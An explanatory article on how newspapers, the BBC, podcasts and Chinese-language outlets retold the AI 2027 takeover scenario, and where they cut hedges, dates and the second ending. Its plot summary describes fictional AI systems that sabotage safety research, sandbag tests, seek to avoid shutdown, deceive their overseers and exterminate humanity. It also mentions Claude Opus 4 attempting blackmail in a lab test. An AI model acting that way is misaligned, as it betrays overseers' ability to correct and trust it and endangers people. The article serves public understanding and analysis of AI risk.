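# How popular media receive AI takeover scenarios

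## What an AI takeover scenario is

An AI takeover scenario is a concrete account, usually with dates, of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could gain control over humanity. People survive without power in some scenarios and die out in others. Researchers and forecasters write most of them, and newspapers, broadcasters, podcasts and video channels retell them to people who may never read the originals. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published as a website in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a story whose events are its writers' best guesses about the future, backed by estimates.

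Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The stage before it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a skilled person can. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. The term covers both a chatbot that flatters users because flattery earned high ratings in training and a system that plots against its developers. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a world where everyone survives under machine rule still counts. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often quote one without giving a deadline or defining doom, which makes even identical figures hard to compare. A takeover scenario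 describes only one route to such a catastrophe, so someone may find that scenario very unlikely and still have a high p(doom).

### The plot of AI 2027

AI 2027 uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its American competitors three to nine months behind it. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps build the next. Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025, soon raises the pace of algorithmic progress by half. Agent-2 triples that pace in January 2027, and in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but bottlenecks elsewhere limit the overall gain in research speed to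 a factor of four. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

The models gradually drift away from their makers' intentions. OpenBrain writes principles for each model to follow, but its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a few checkable areas, the training process cannot distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, while Agent-3 is misaligned but not plotting anything. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it knows that these goals differ from OpenBrain's. It also reasons in "neuralese", streams of numbers that humans cannot read, whereas earlier models reasoned in readable text. It quietly sabotages the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor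 loyal to itself.

Agent-3, acting as monitor, catches Agent-4. When OpenBrain adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of the model's internal workings also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*, a public outcry follows, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. *AI 2027* thus forecasts a burst of news coverage as part of its plot. The story then splits according to whether a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

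In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, and it wins their trust through fairly ordinary lobbying done extremely well. In 2029 the United States and China end an arms race by replacing their rival systems with a joint model, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it serves their people, but it inherits the distorted goals of the two systems it replaces, which had agreed on this between themselves. Most diseases are then cured, poverty ends, and there is no sign of treachery. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment to its factories. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical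 spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. The year in the title is when superintelligence arrives, not when humanity goes extinct, a distinction that some later headlines missed.

In the slowdown ending, two members change sides and the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, and researchers question isolated copies about the same piece of work. The copies cannot agree on a cover story and contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models that reason in English, and uses them to develop Safer-4, a superintelligence that seems to be aligned, by April 2028. DeepCent's AI remains misaligned, and Safer-4 secures its cooperation by offering it a share of the resources of space. Humanity survives and begins to settle the solar system. But a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives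 and officials controls the AI, and Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that rule by such a group could fairly "be described as technofeudalism".

### What the authors claimed for it

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting initiative at RAND, an American research institute. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Dean was a computer science student at Harvard, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material in a livelier style. On the site's opening page they say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they recommend neither ending. They acknowledge that a concrete scenario depicts only one of many possible futures, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. In the foreword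 to the PDF edition of *AI 2027* they say they do not want to hype AI, but they call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Kokotajlo's introduction, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, is more modest, saying that they are "highly uncertain" and hope the story will "rhyme with reality".

They wrote forward from the present, drafting one period, asking what would happen next, and drafting that, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the moves of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process produced the race ending but not quite the slowdown ending, which they wrote afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful branch from the same premises. The slowdown ending is therefore a guess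 about how humans would most likely keep control if they did keep it.

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Many early readers missed them, Alexander complained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), though he thought they lifted the scenario from a "cool story" to a contribution backed by research. The timelines supplement estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of coding task AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. It then adds estimates of the gap between METR's test tasks and real work. The takeoff supplement covers the development from superhuman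 coder to superintelligence. For each stage, it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortens that time according to how much AI labour would speed up the work. In the story, this development takes nine months, from March to December 2027.

AI 2027 has much firmer support for the beginning of its plot than for the end. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends straight trend lines. For 2027, the team thinks the pace could be up to about five times slower or faster, and it finds no consensus in the literature on which goals such systems would have. By the time of the committee's vote, the team is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it likens to predicting the chess moves of a far stronger player. The extinction in 2030 comes later still. The team has also had to revise the firmer part. In July 2025 it made updates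 that moved its median forecast for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December it corrected a graph whose curve it had generated wrongly.

The authors' median dates were already later than the story's when it was published. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened, while the mode is the single likeliest year. The two can differ when the possible dates extend far into the future. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

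Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, his median moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and, Alexander admitted, because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035.

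### Related scenarios and older stories

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The blog post described the next five years of AI and stopped short of AGI. He and his co-authors credit it with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out their steps), sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also lists misses: the export controls came in 2022, not 2024 as predicted, and the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. These judges are sympathetic, but the post is public and anyone can check it. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* uses a similar device, a fictional company called OpenEye whose models become too dangerous to release without safeguards. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team moved from forecasting to advice with "AI 2040: Plan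 A". Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo defending such recommendations even for an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, all humans will die. In their account, developers train such systems rather than design them part by part, so they cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. Almost any set of goals would be better served by using the matter and energy that humans need to live, and humans would lose the contest. The book includes a takeover story about an AI named Sable,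 which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration because they are confident of the ending but not of the route. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes the route in detail and makes the outcome depend on a committee vote.

Audiences already knew stories of machine takeover when they met these accounts. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill all but one human being. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American and Soviet defence computers link up and impose joint rule, an arrangement similar to the bargain behind Consensus-1. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet turns on humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world and draw power from their bodies. An unsigned Chinese blog post from April 2025 (yfgit2012, 2025) called the endings of *AI 2027* hackneyed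 for this reason, citing *The Matrix*. This is only one reader's view, but the association comes easily, and critics later made it an objection. The comparison is only partly apt, because Skynet's victims fight back for decades, whereas Consensus-1 waits until nobody could resist, so there is no war. *AI 2027* anticipates the association with fiction, as its officials underestimate AI partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction".

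A forecast in story form can look much like a novel, but a forecaster should choose likely events, while a novelist may choose an unlikely one because it is moving. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of about 11%. This does not matter to a novel's reader, but a forecast's reader has to keep it in mind, because added detail tends to make a story feel more likely while making it less so. A forecast can also be checked against events as its dates pass. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters did this and estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the story's pace. They were assessing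 their own work, and the comparison covered only the part of the plot before any AI system turns on its makers.

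## How newspapers and broadcasters retold AI 2027

AI 2027 is about 50 pages long, by Kokotajlo's estimate in a 2026 interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A newspaper column has room for two or three pages, and a short video for less, so journalists pick a few milestones and compress what happens between them. They then add pictures, a critic's comment and a headline. Journalists treat most subjects this way and usually do little damage, but they distort a forecast more because its meaning depends on how confident the forecasters are, and statements of confidence are easy to cut.

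The layout of *AI 2027* makes its warnings about uncertainty easier to leave out. The story runs down the page in the present tense, while many of the warnings sit in boxes that a reader has to open. Some of the uncertainty never enters the plot, so even a perfect retelling of the plot omits it. In a blog post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the team supposed, as an example, that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening. A story made of the most likely events would include none of them, since each probably won't happen. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and any of them could delay the whole timeline.

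### From a column to a digest

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reprints the column that the *New York Times* ran the week AI 2027 came out. The columnist had visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office in Berkeley, where Kokotajlo wrote four abbreviations on a whiteboard: SC (superhuman coder), SAR (superhuman AI researcher), SIAR (superintelligent AI researcher) and ASI (artificial superintelligence). The column is structured around them. It keeps three elements of the plot: the theft by Chinese spies, the engineers who discover that their models are deceiving them, and the progression from Agent-1 to Agent-4.

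The column's summary stops in late 2027, "when the scenario ends", with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. In AI 2027, this is roughly where the committee votes and the story splits. The column doesn't include human extinction or the shutdown of Agent-4 as part of the forecast. Instead, the columnist asked Kokotajlo what would come next. Kokotajlo said that if things went well, most people's lives might look much the same, with robot factories in special zones nearby. If things went badly, he said, "Maybe the sky would be filled with pollution, and the people would be dead?" Readers get a good and a bad outcome, but only as remarks in conversation, without the decisions that lead to them.

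The columnist described AI 2027 as "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" whose plot points are its authors' best guesses. For an opposing view, the columnist quoted Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who had read the report and said that the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". The columnist doesn't specify which step Farhadi rejects. The columnist also raised more useful doubts, saying that a superhuman coder might not automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence requires and that progress may not be smooth and exponential.

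Some of the certainty in the coverage came from the forecasters. Kokotajlo told the columnist that AI systems would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". His median forecast for AGI had already moved to 2028, but the column does not mention this.

*Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, in The Week, which condenses articles from other publications, gives the scenario two sentences. They say that superintelligence could emerge by 2027 and that it could then pursue goals at odds with human interests. Both come from a newsletter by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, who goes on to call the forecast "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The piece leaves out the plot and both endings, and it includes no comment from the scenario's authors. It opens with laboratory tests, including one in which Anthropic's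 Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented situation. The word "apocalypse" appears only once below the headline, in a remark by Steven Levy of *Wired* that fears of one may be overblown.

News stories can easily keep the hedges in AI 2027. Digital Journal, for example, conceded in its first line that its headline was "rather stark", then quoted the scenario's introduction, including the words "best guess".

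### Eight minutes on the BBC

BBC World Service's film *AI2027*, released on 1 August 2025, involves all of these newsroom steps. Its makers cut the plot to a few minutes of narration, illustrated it with text-to-video tools, and interviewed a critic and one of the scenario's authors. The table divides the film, which runs 8 minutes 11 seconds (491 seconds), at the BBC's own chapter marks.

| Start | Chapter | Seconds | Share of film |
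|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Introduction | 35 | 7% |
| 0:35 | OpenBrain reaches AGI in 2027 | 115 | 23% |
| 2:30 | Superintelligence in late 2027 | 81 | 16% |
| 3:51 | Mass job losses from 2028 | 49 | 10% |
| 4:40 | Peace deal in 2029 | 18 | 4% |
| 4:58 | Extinction in 2035 | 41 | 8% |
| 5:39 | Gary Marcus's criticism | 74 | 15% |
| 6:53 | Thomas Larsen on the alternative ending | 78 | 16% |

In BBC World Service's film *AI2027*, the story from AGI to extinction takes 304 seconds, or 62% of the film, and the killing itself takes one sentence of narration. Larsen's chapter spends less time on the second ending, the slowdown, than its title suggests. About a third of the chapter's words in the transcript go to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promises a gentle rise of superintelligence, and to a closing line about the race. This leaves roughly 50 seconds for the slowdown ending, a tenth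 of the film, and it starts 84% of the way through.

The BBC's version is still fairer than most short retellings. It gives Marcus enough time to say that he considers the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", yet likes it as a motivation to think about regulation and treaties. The narrator also cites the precedent of driverless cars, which people ten years ago expected to see everywhere but which only a few cities have. Before reaching the extinction, the narrator uses "predict" six times and "imagine" three times, never with a probability.

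The film leaves out the committee and its vote. The safety team wants to bring back Agent-3, but others "successfully argue" that China is too close behind, and viewers don't learn that the story forks here. The film also makes the evidence against Agent-4 stronger than it is in AI 2027. The narrator says the team catches Agent-4 secretly building a successor aligned to its own goals, whereas in AI 2027 the team has test anomalies and probe readings that might be false alarms. That uncertainty helps explain why sensible people might vote to continue, but in the film the company merely looks reckless.

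The narrator openly says that AI made the pictures, and a caption in the BBC's Pidgin text version credits Veo, Google's video generator. But the script is sometimes written as if the clips were news footage. As AI-generated protesters march against OpenBrain, a fictional company, the narrator says, "The anger here is palpable," like a correspondent at a real demonstration.

### The extinction date and the second ending

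The date on which humanity dies and the ending in which it survives are easy to follow from one retelling to the next.

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 releases its weapons in mid-2030. The scenario's next paragraph mentions 2035, but by then the humans are dead and machines have put rings of satellites around the sun. The website gives the slowdown and race endings equal standing, and readers choose which to open when they reach the committee's decision.

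AI 2027 puts the weapons in "mid-2030", but the BBC's narrator puts them in "the mid-2030s", and the video's chapter mark has humanity dying out in 2035. Most likely, someone misread "mid-2030" as "mid-2030s", although the BBC may have had another reason. The next sentence fits this guess, since a new decade dawns after the deaths in AI 2027 and a new era dawns "by 2040" in the film. The film's introduction describes a utopia "about a decade from now" and puts extinction within five years of that, which could mean as late as 2040. In the written description below the video, AI goes rogue in 2027 and extinction follows "within a decade", which could include 2030. The other dates put extinction about five years or more later than AI 2027 does, which made the forecast less urgent.

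The retelling keeps AI 2027's second ending but treats it as secondary. The narrator introduces it after the critic has spoken, calling it "a less deadly scenario". Larsen does mention its main drawback, the concentration of power in a few hands.

Three days later the *Free Press Journal*, an Indian newspaper, published an article about the BBC film. Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, wrote that AI will go rogue in 2027 and "will destroy all of humanity by 2037". Nobody in the film mentions 2037, which seems to come from adding the "within a decade" in the BBC's description to 2027. The date in the original scenario is seven years earlier. The article's dates are also inconsistent, because the "next ten years" in its headline would end in 2035.

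Kanchwala's article also has a more certain tone than the BBC's. The BBC's title was a question about how AI "might" destroy humanity. Kanchwala's headline starts with a question too, but continues with "Chilling Footage Of Exactly How It Will Happen". The article says that AI generated the video and remarks on the irony, but "footage" normally means a recording of something that happened.

The article omits the slowdown ending. It says that by 2030 AI could be so capable that "resistance or regulation would be futile", which is hard to reconcile with an ending in which two changed votes save humanity. It also replaces Marcus with unnamed critics who call the paper "speculative fiction cloaked in science", a phrase nobody uses in the film. In the article, the dangerous systems began as tools "to optimize global decision-making", whereas in AI 2027 OpenBrain built its agents to speed up AI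 research.

This is a single chain of retellings, and the last is a brief item about someone else's video, so it does not show how common such errors are. But not all the errors began with that last item. The BBC got the date wrong even though it had an author on camera, and the *Free Press Journal* was the first to leave out the second ending.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* also caused confusion about what happens in 2027. The headline of the BBC's Pidgin text version, *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, translates roughly as "Is this how AI could destroy human beings in 2027?", but the article's first sentence has people disappearing within ten years. RealClearBooks' *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025) described *AI 2027* as a report on how AI "could conquer humanity by the year 2027". That description is defensible because, in the scenario's race ending,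 December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future, although the killing comes later. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast of long interviews, gave separate dates in its introduction for AGI (by 2027) and AI takeover (by 2030).

The AI 2027 team had tried to qualify the year from the beginning. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried Alexander's introduction in April 2025 with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November, the team added a note to the opening page of AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings" about the year.

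### Interviews of an hour or more

Kokotajlo was careful about dates in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a long interview for the *New York Times* podcast "Interesting Times". As soon as they turned to the forecast, he asked to add a disclaimer that it was "just one particular scenario", that events could move faster or slower, and that his current guess was 2028. Douthat replied that an extra year of human civilisation was very exciting. The transcript was still given the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", among others, and Douthat asks in his introduction when Skynet will be fully operational.

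The conversation ran for 59 minutes, according to the listing for Douthat, which left time to discuss an objection in detail. Douthat doubted that robots could spread as fast as they do in the story. He argued that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber overnight, but factories need land and supply chains, which humans control. He would bet on five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable, though he expected it to go substantially faster, and pointed to the story's special economic zones, where governments remove the red tape. He later added that the difference between one year and five might not matter much politically, because leaders who spend all five years trusting systems that deceive them are no better placed at the end. Listeners learn from this exchange that an objection can change the forecast's dates without changing its ending. Farhadi's quotation in the newspaper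 column was too short to allow a similar discussion.

Douthat discussed both endings and questioned the good one, which seemed to him incompatible with representative democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that it would be by default, because whoever controls the superintelligences would hold nearly all the wealth and military power. He thought people could in principle build democratic checks on that power, and compared them to the checks on the United States Army.

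In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) reached the two endings even sooner, because Frazier, a law scholar who hosts the Lawfare podcast, opened by asking for the best and the worst case. Kokotajlo first warned that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. He said the team would have portrayed a whole spread of futures with infinite time, but chose two because its resources were limited. He then pointed out that in both endings, superintelligent systems enter the economy and the military in 2028, and the United States and China make a deal instead of going to war. The endings differ in who controls the AI, and in the bad one this becomes apparent only when it is too late. The BBC's version, with a deadly scenario followed by a less deadly one, leaves out this similarity and with it much of the reason for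 worrying about hidden misalignment. Lifland added that the transformation could come within three years or five, or maybe ten or twenty, a range that no short piece repeated.

The longest treatment was Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode, also called *AI 2027*, which lasted three hours and four minutes. Patel wrote that he "came in skeptical". He, Alexander and Kokotajlo spent almost an hour (24:33 to 1:24:05 in Patel's published time marks) discussing whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all and whether superintelligence could transform science. The chapter on the mid-2027 branch point lasted 8 minutes 25 seconds, longer than the entire BBC film.

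*Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, gave Kokotajlo only part of an episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, between a segment on import tariffs and one on whether Meta had cheated on a benchmark. The hosts still introduced his work as predictions about how AI "could" transform the world.

Long interviews have their own weakness, because often the only people present are the authors and a host who is not an AI researcher. Douthat called his own testing of the argument limited, and Frazier called himself "a humble law professor". Neither programme had an outside expert such as Farhadi or Marcus. Some of the more technical criticism came from elsewhere, and the team collected it in its post on reactions to *AI 2027*. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, argued that high benchmark scores would not carry over to real work as quickly as the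 scenario assumes. Lifland replied in the comments that the team's timelines forecast already includes an estimate of that gap. Philip answered that it left out the private data held by specialist firms, and that an AI which succeeds 80% of the time is far too unreliable to act alone in something like cyberwarfare. On the podcast *Risky Business*, Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed whether AI could manipulate people as well as it does in the scenario. The team answered that its overall forecast would be the same if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation.

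### AI 2027 beside "normal technology"

Some writers balanced their coverage by comparing AI 2027 with a rival view of the future, usually "AI as Normal Technology". That paper, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. The *New Yorker* compared the two, as did Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), which presented AI 2027 as a "choose your own adventure". The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein had also used the same pair of papers by the time Programmable Mutter published *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

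Comparing AI 2027 with Narayanan and Kapoor's account helps readers more than two sentences from a critic. Farhadi could criticize the scenario without offering an alternative, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have an account of their own that could also turn out wrong. In the interviews, Kokotajlo and Lifland talked about how fast their scenario might unfold and where it might branch. The comparison raises a different kind of uncertainty, which is that the whole scenario may rest on a mistaken idea of what AI is.

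Casting the two camps as opposites also makes them look further apart than they are. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes a good deal of agreement about the near term. Both sides expect AI to work mostly as a normal tool until strong AGI arrives. They think existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, but that high scores do not mean AI can automate the corresponding jobs. They also expect systems to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They disagree fundamentally about the longer run but share many policy priorities, which a journalist who wants a contrast has little reason to mention.

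## How Chinese-language outlets covered AI 2027

English-language retellings of AI 2027 left out hedges, dates and sometimes the second ending, and many Chinese-language ones also left out China. The first study of the Chinese-language retellings, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, by jeanne_ and eeeee, was posted in spring 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites whose members often write about AI risk. The pair searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then looked for more with Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. They describe nine pieces: an article that ran on mainstream news sites, a forum thread, two videos and five posts that they class as personal blogs.

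All nine pieces date from 4 to 6 April 2025, just after AI 2027 appeared on 3 April. Such a short window favours quick summaries, because writers had little time to read a long report in English and write a considered reply. The nine are also not a random sample, so the shares below describe these pieces and not Chinese media in general.

### What the nine pieces kept and cut

China plays a large and unflattering part in *AI 2027*. It steals Agent-2's weights, and its AI later strikes deals with the American one. The story also touches on a democratic revolution and a coup against the Chinese Communist Party. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as real Chinese companies with strong AGI projects.

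The most prominent of the nine pieces announced that the "doomsday timeline" had arrived and that humans would become NPCs, the background characters in a game that players don't control. 新智元 ("New Intelligence Era") published it on the Chinese app WeChat less than a day after AI 2027 came out. Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a state media outlet, then carried it. The article starts with a timeline of eight entries, from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 consolidating its power in December 2027. None of the entries mentions China, and the timeline leaves out both China's awakening to AGI in mid-2026 and the theft in February 2027.

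Cutting DeepCent damages the argument, because the committee keeps using Agent-4 mainly out of fear of DeepCent. Without it, a company in the story loses control of its AI for no obvious reason.

Liu Pangpang, writing on Tencent News in a lighter tone, made a similar cut, leaving out DeepCent and the rivalry between the US and China. Liu called AI 2027 scare-mongering but worth reading, and explained that humanity's fate depends on misalignment. The only reference to China that Liu kept was the line about the country waking up in mid-2026. Liu asked, with a smiling emoji, whether "we" hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule.

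The two videos appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese site similar to YouTube. A creator called 7okis translated and summarised most of the plot, including most of the early scenes involving China. 7okis covered only the hopeful slowdown ending, leaving out its protests against the Chinese government, and told viewers to look up the race ending for themselves.

The other video was a subtitled excerpt from Patel's podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. It contains the interview's first four sections in their original order and runs for 46 minutes, a quarter of the original. The sections on misalignment and the race with China are missing, which suggested to jeanne_ and eeeee that the editor preferred the philosophical questions and censored those about control and power. But someone who simply stopped subtitling after 46 minutes would have produced the same video, and the first missing section,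 on whether superintelligence can transform science, is an unlikely target for censorship.

Liu Wei's personal blog had the most thorough analysis. Liu added objections about energy and data, and compared the timeline with slower forecasts, including surveys of AI researchers. He kept the theft, China's failure to catch up and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, though he lightly disguised China as "East Big" (东大). He left out the slowdown ending, which made the outcome look more inevitable than it does in AI 2027. He also wrote that DeepCent was founded in mid-2026, but in the story the company already exists by then, and the government gathers its AI effort around it. His blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from mainland China, so he may live elsewhere. If he does, his frankness is little evidence of what writers on the mainland can say.

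The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a user asked on 4 April what people thought of the predictions and got at least 36 answers. One person took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier successes, while others questioned its assumptions about alignment or suspected that its real purpose was to influence American policy. Many objected to China's role as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI people would hate China when, by this user's figure, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants.

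The most faithful retelling was a short Juejin post titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It includes the arms race, the theft, the extinction by bioweapon, and the ending in which a small American committee aligns its AI just in time. It also explains that competition pushes both countries to cut corners on safety, which the "doomsday timeline" leaves out.

| Piece | Where it ran | Views | US–China competition |
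|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday timeline" article | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Absent |
| Question thread | Zhihu | 155,480 | Discussed at length |
| 7okis's walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 | Included |
| Excerpt from Patel's interview | Bilibili | 844 | Absent |
| Post by "AI Fish PhD" | Weibo | Unknown | Brief mention |
| Liu Wei's analysis | Personal blog | Unknown | Included |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin | 24 | Included |
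| Liu Pangpang's post | Tencent News | Unknown | Absent, apart from the joke |
| Short summary | Yumiok.com | Unknown | Absent |

### Science fiction as cover

jeanne_ and eeeee argue that the Juejin writer could discuss China's ambitions, stolen models and even Taiwan because the post's title called it all science fiction. This is plausible, since a writer can say that an invented China is not the real one, but they infer it from the finished post and report no contact with its author. The author may have thought that AI 2027 was science fiction, like the two Zhihu users who dismissed it as "semi-science fiction". The post also had only 24 views, so its author had little need to protect it by calling it fiction.

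The other pieces give mixed support to the idea that treating the scenario as fiction makes it safer to discuss China. 7okis compared the plot to Philip K. Dick's stories and the game *Universal Paperclips* and kept most of the scenes involving China, which fits. But Liu Pangpang cut the rivalry despite treating AI 2027 as a not entirely serious thought experiment, and the Weibo writer mentioned the rivalry while insisting that AI 2027 was not science fiction.

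If the label did protect the Juejin writer, it was because of the politics, since superintelligence was a respectable subject. In *ASI*, a report by scholars from several universities, Yang (2025) urged readers to treat superintelligence as an approaching reality and not just as science fiction. Yang's group launched the report at Fudan University in Shanghai on 26 April, three weeks after the Juejin post, and described its position as a minority view. By July 2026, ShanghaiTech University's discussion note *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI") described AGI as having moved within a decade from fringe science-fiction conjecture to a core engineering goal of the leading laboratories.

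### The 76 pages

Several of the nine pieces give the length of AI 2027 as 76 pages, but the document has 71. A shared mistake like this is better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two writers who both report that Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 may each have read it in the original. The 76-page figure appears in New Intelligence Era's headline on 4 April and in the Yumiok summary two days later, so the smaller site probably copied the larger one, directly or through others. It is also possible that both used a common source, such as the web version, which might print out at 76 pages.

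The copied page count means that the nine pieces are not independent readings of AI 2027, although their writers may still have read the original, and many of the pieces link to it. The Yumiok summary and the "doomsday timeline" article both leave out China. If the Yumiok writer worked from that article, the omission may have been copied along with the page count, and one decision to cut China would appear in the study as two.

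New Intelligence Era's article ends with two critics, Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose. Roose wrote the *New York Times* column in which Farhadi criticised the forecast, so the writer had probably seen that column. Chinese spies' theft of America's AI secrets appears by the third sentence of The Star's reprint of it, so the writer is unlikely to have left the theft out by accident.

### How many people read about it

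The view counts that jeanne_ and eeeee report don't support their claim that engagement was low "across the board". Only four of the nine pieces have view counts. These total 156,453, and all but 973 of the views were for the Zhihu thread. The readership of the "doomsday timeline" on Sina Finance and The Paper is unknown, and may well have been the largest of all.

"Engagement" also covers both how many people saw a piece and how many responded. The excerpt from Patel's interview had 844 views and 34 favourites, or about one favourite for every 25 views. The Zhihu thread had roughly one answer for every 4,300 views. The comparison is rough because writing an answer takes far more effort than clicking a star, but the small posts seem to have mainly lacked viewers rather than bored the people who found them.

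The same count, 105 views, appears for both 7okis's video and the only full Chinese translation the pair found, which Google's Gemini 2.5 produced. This could be a coincidence or a mistake. Counting the translation separately would leave Zhihu's share above 99%.

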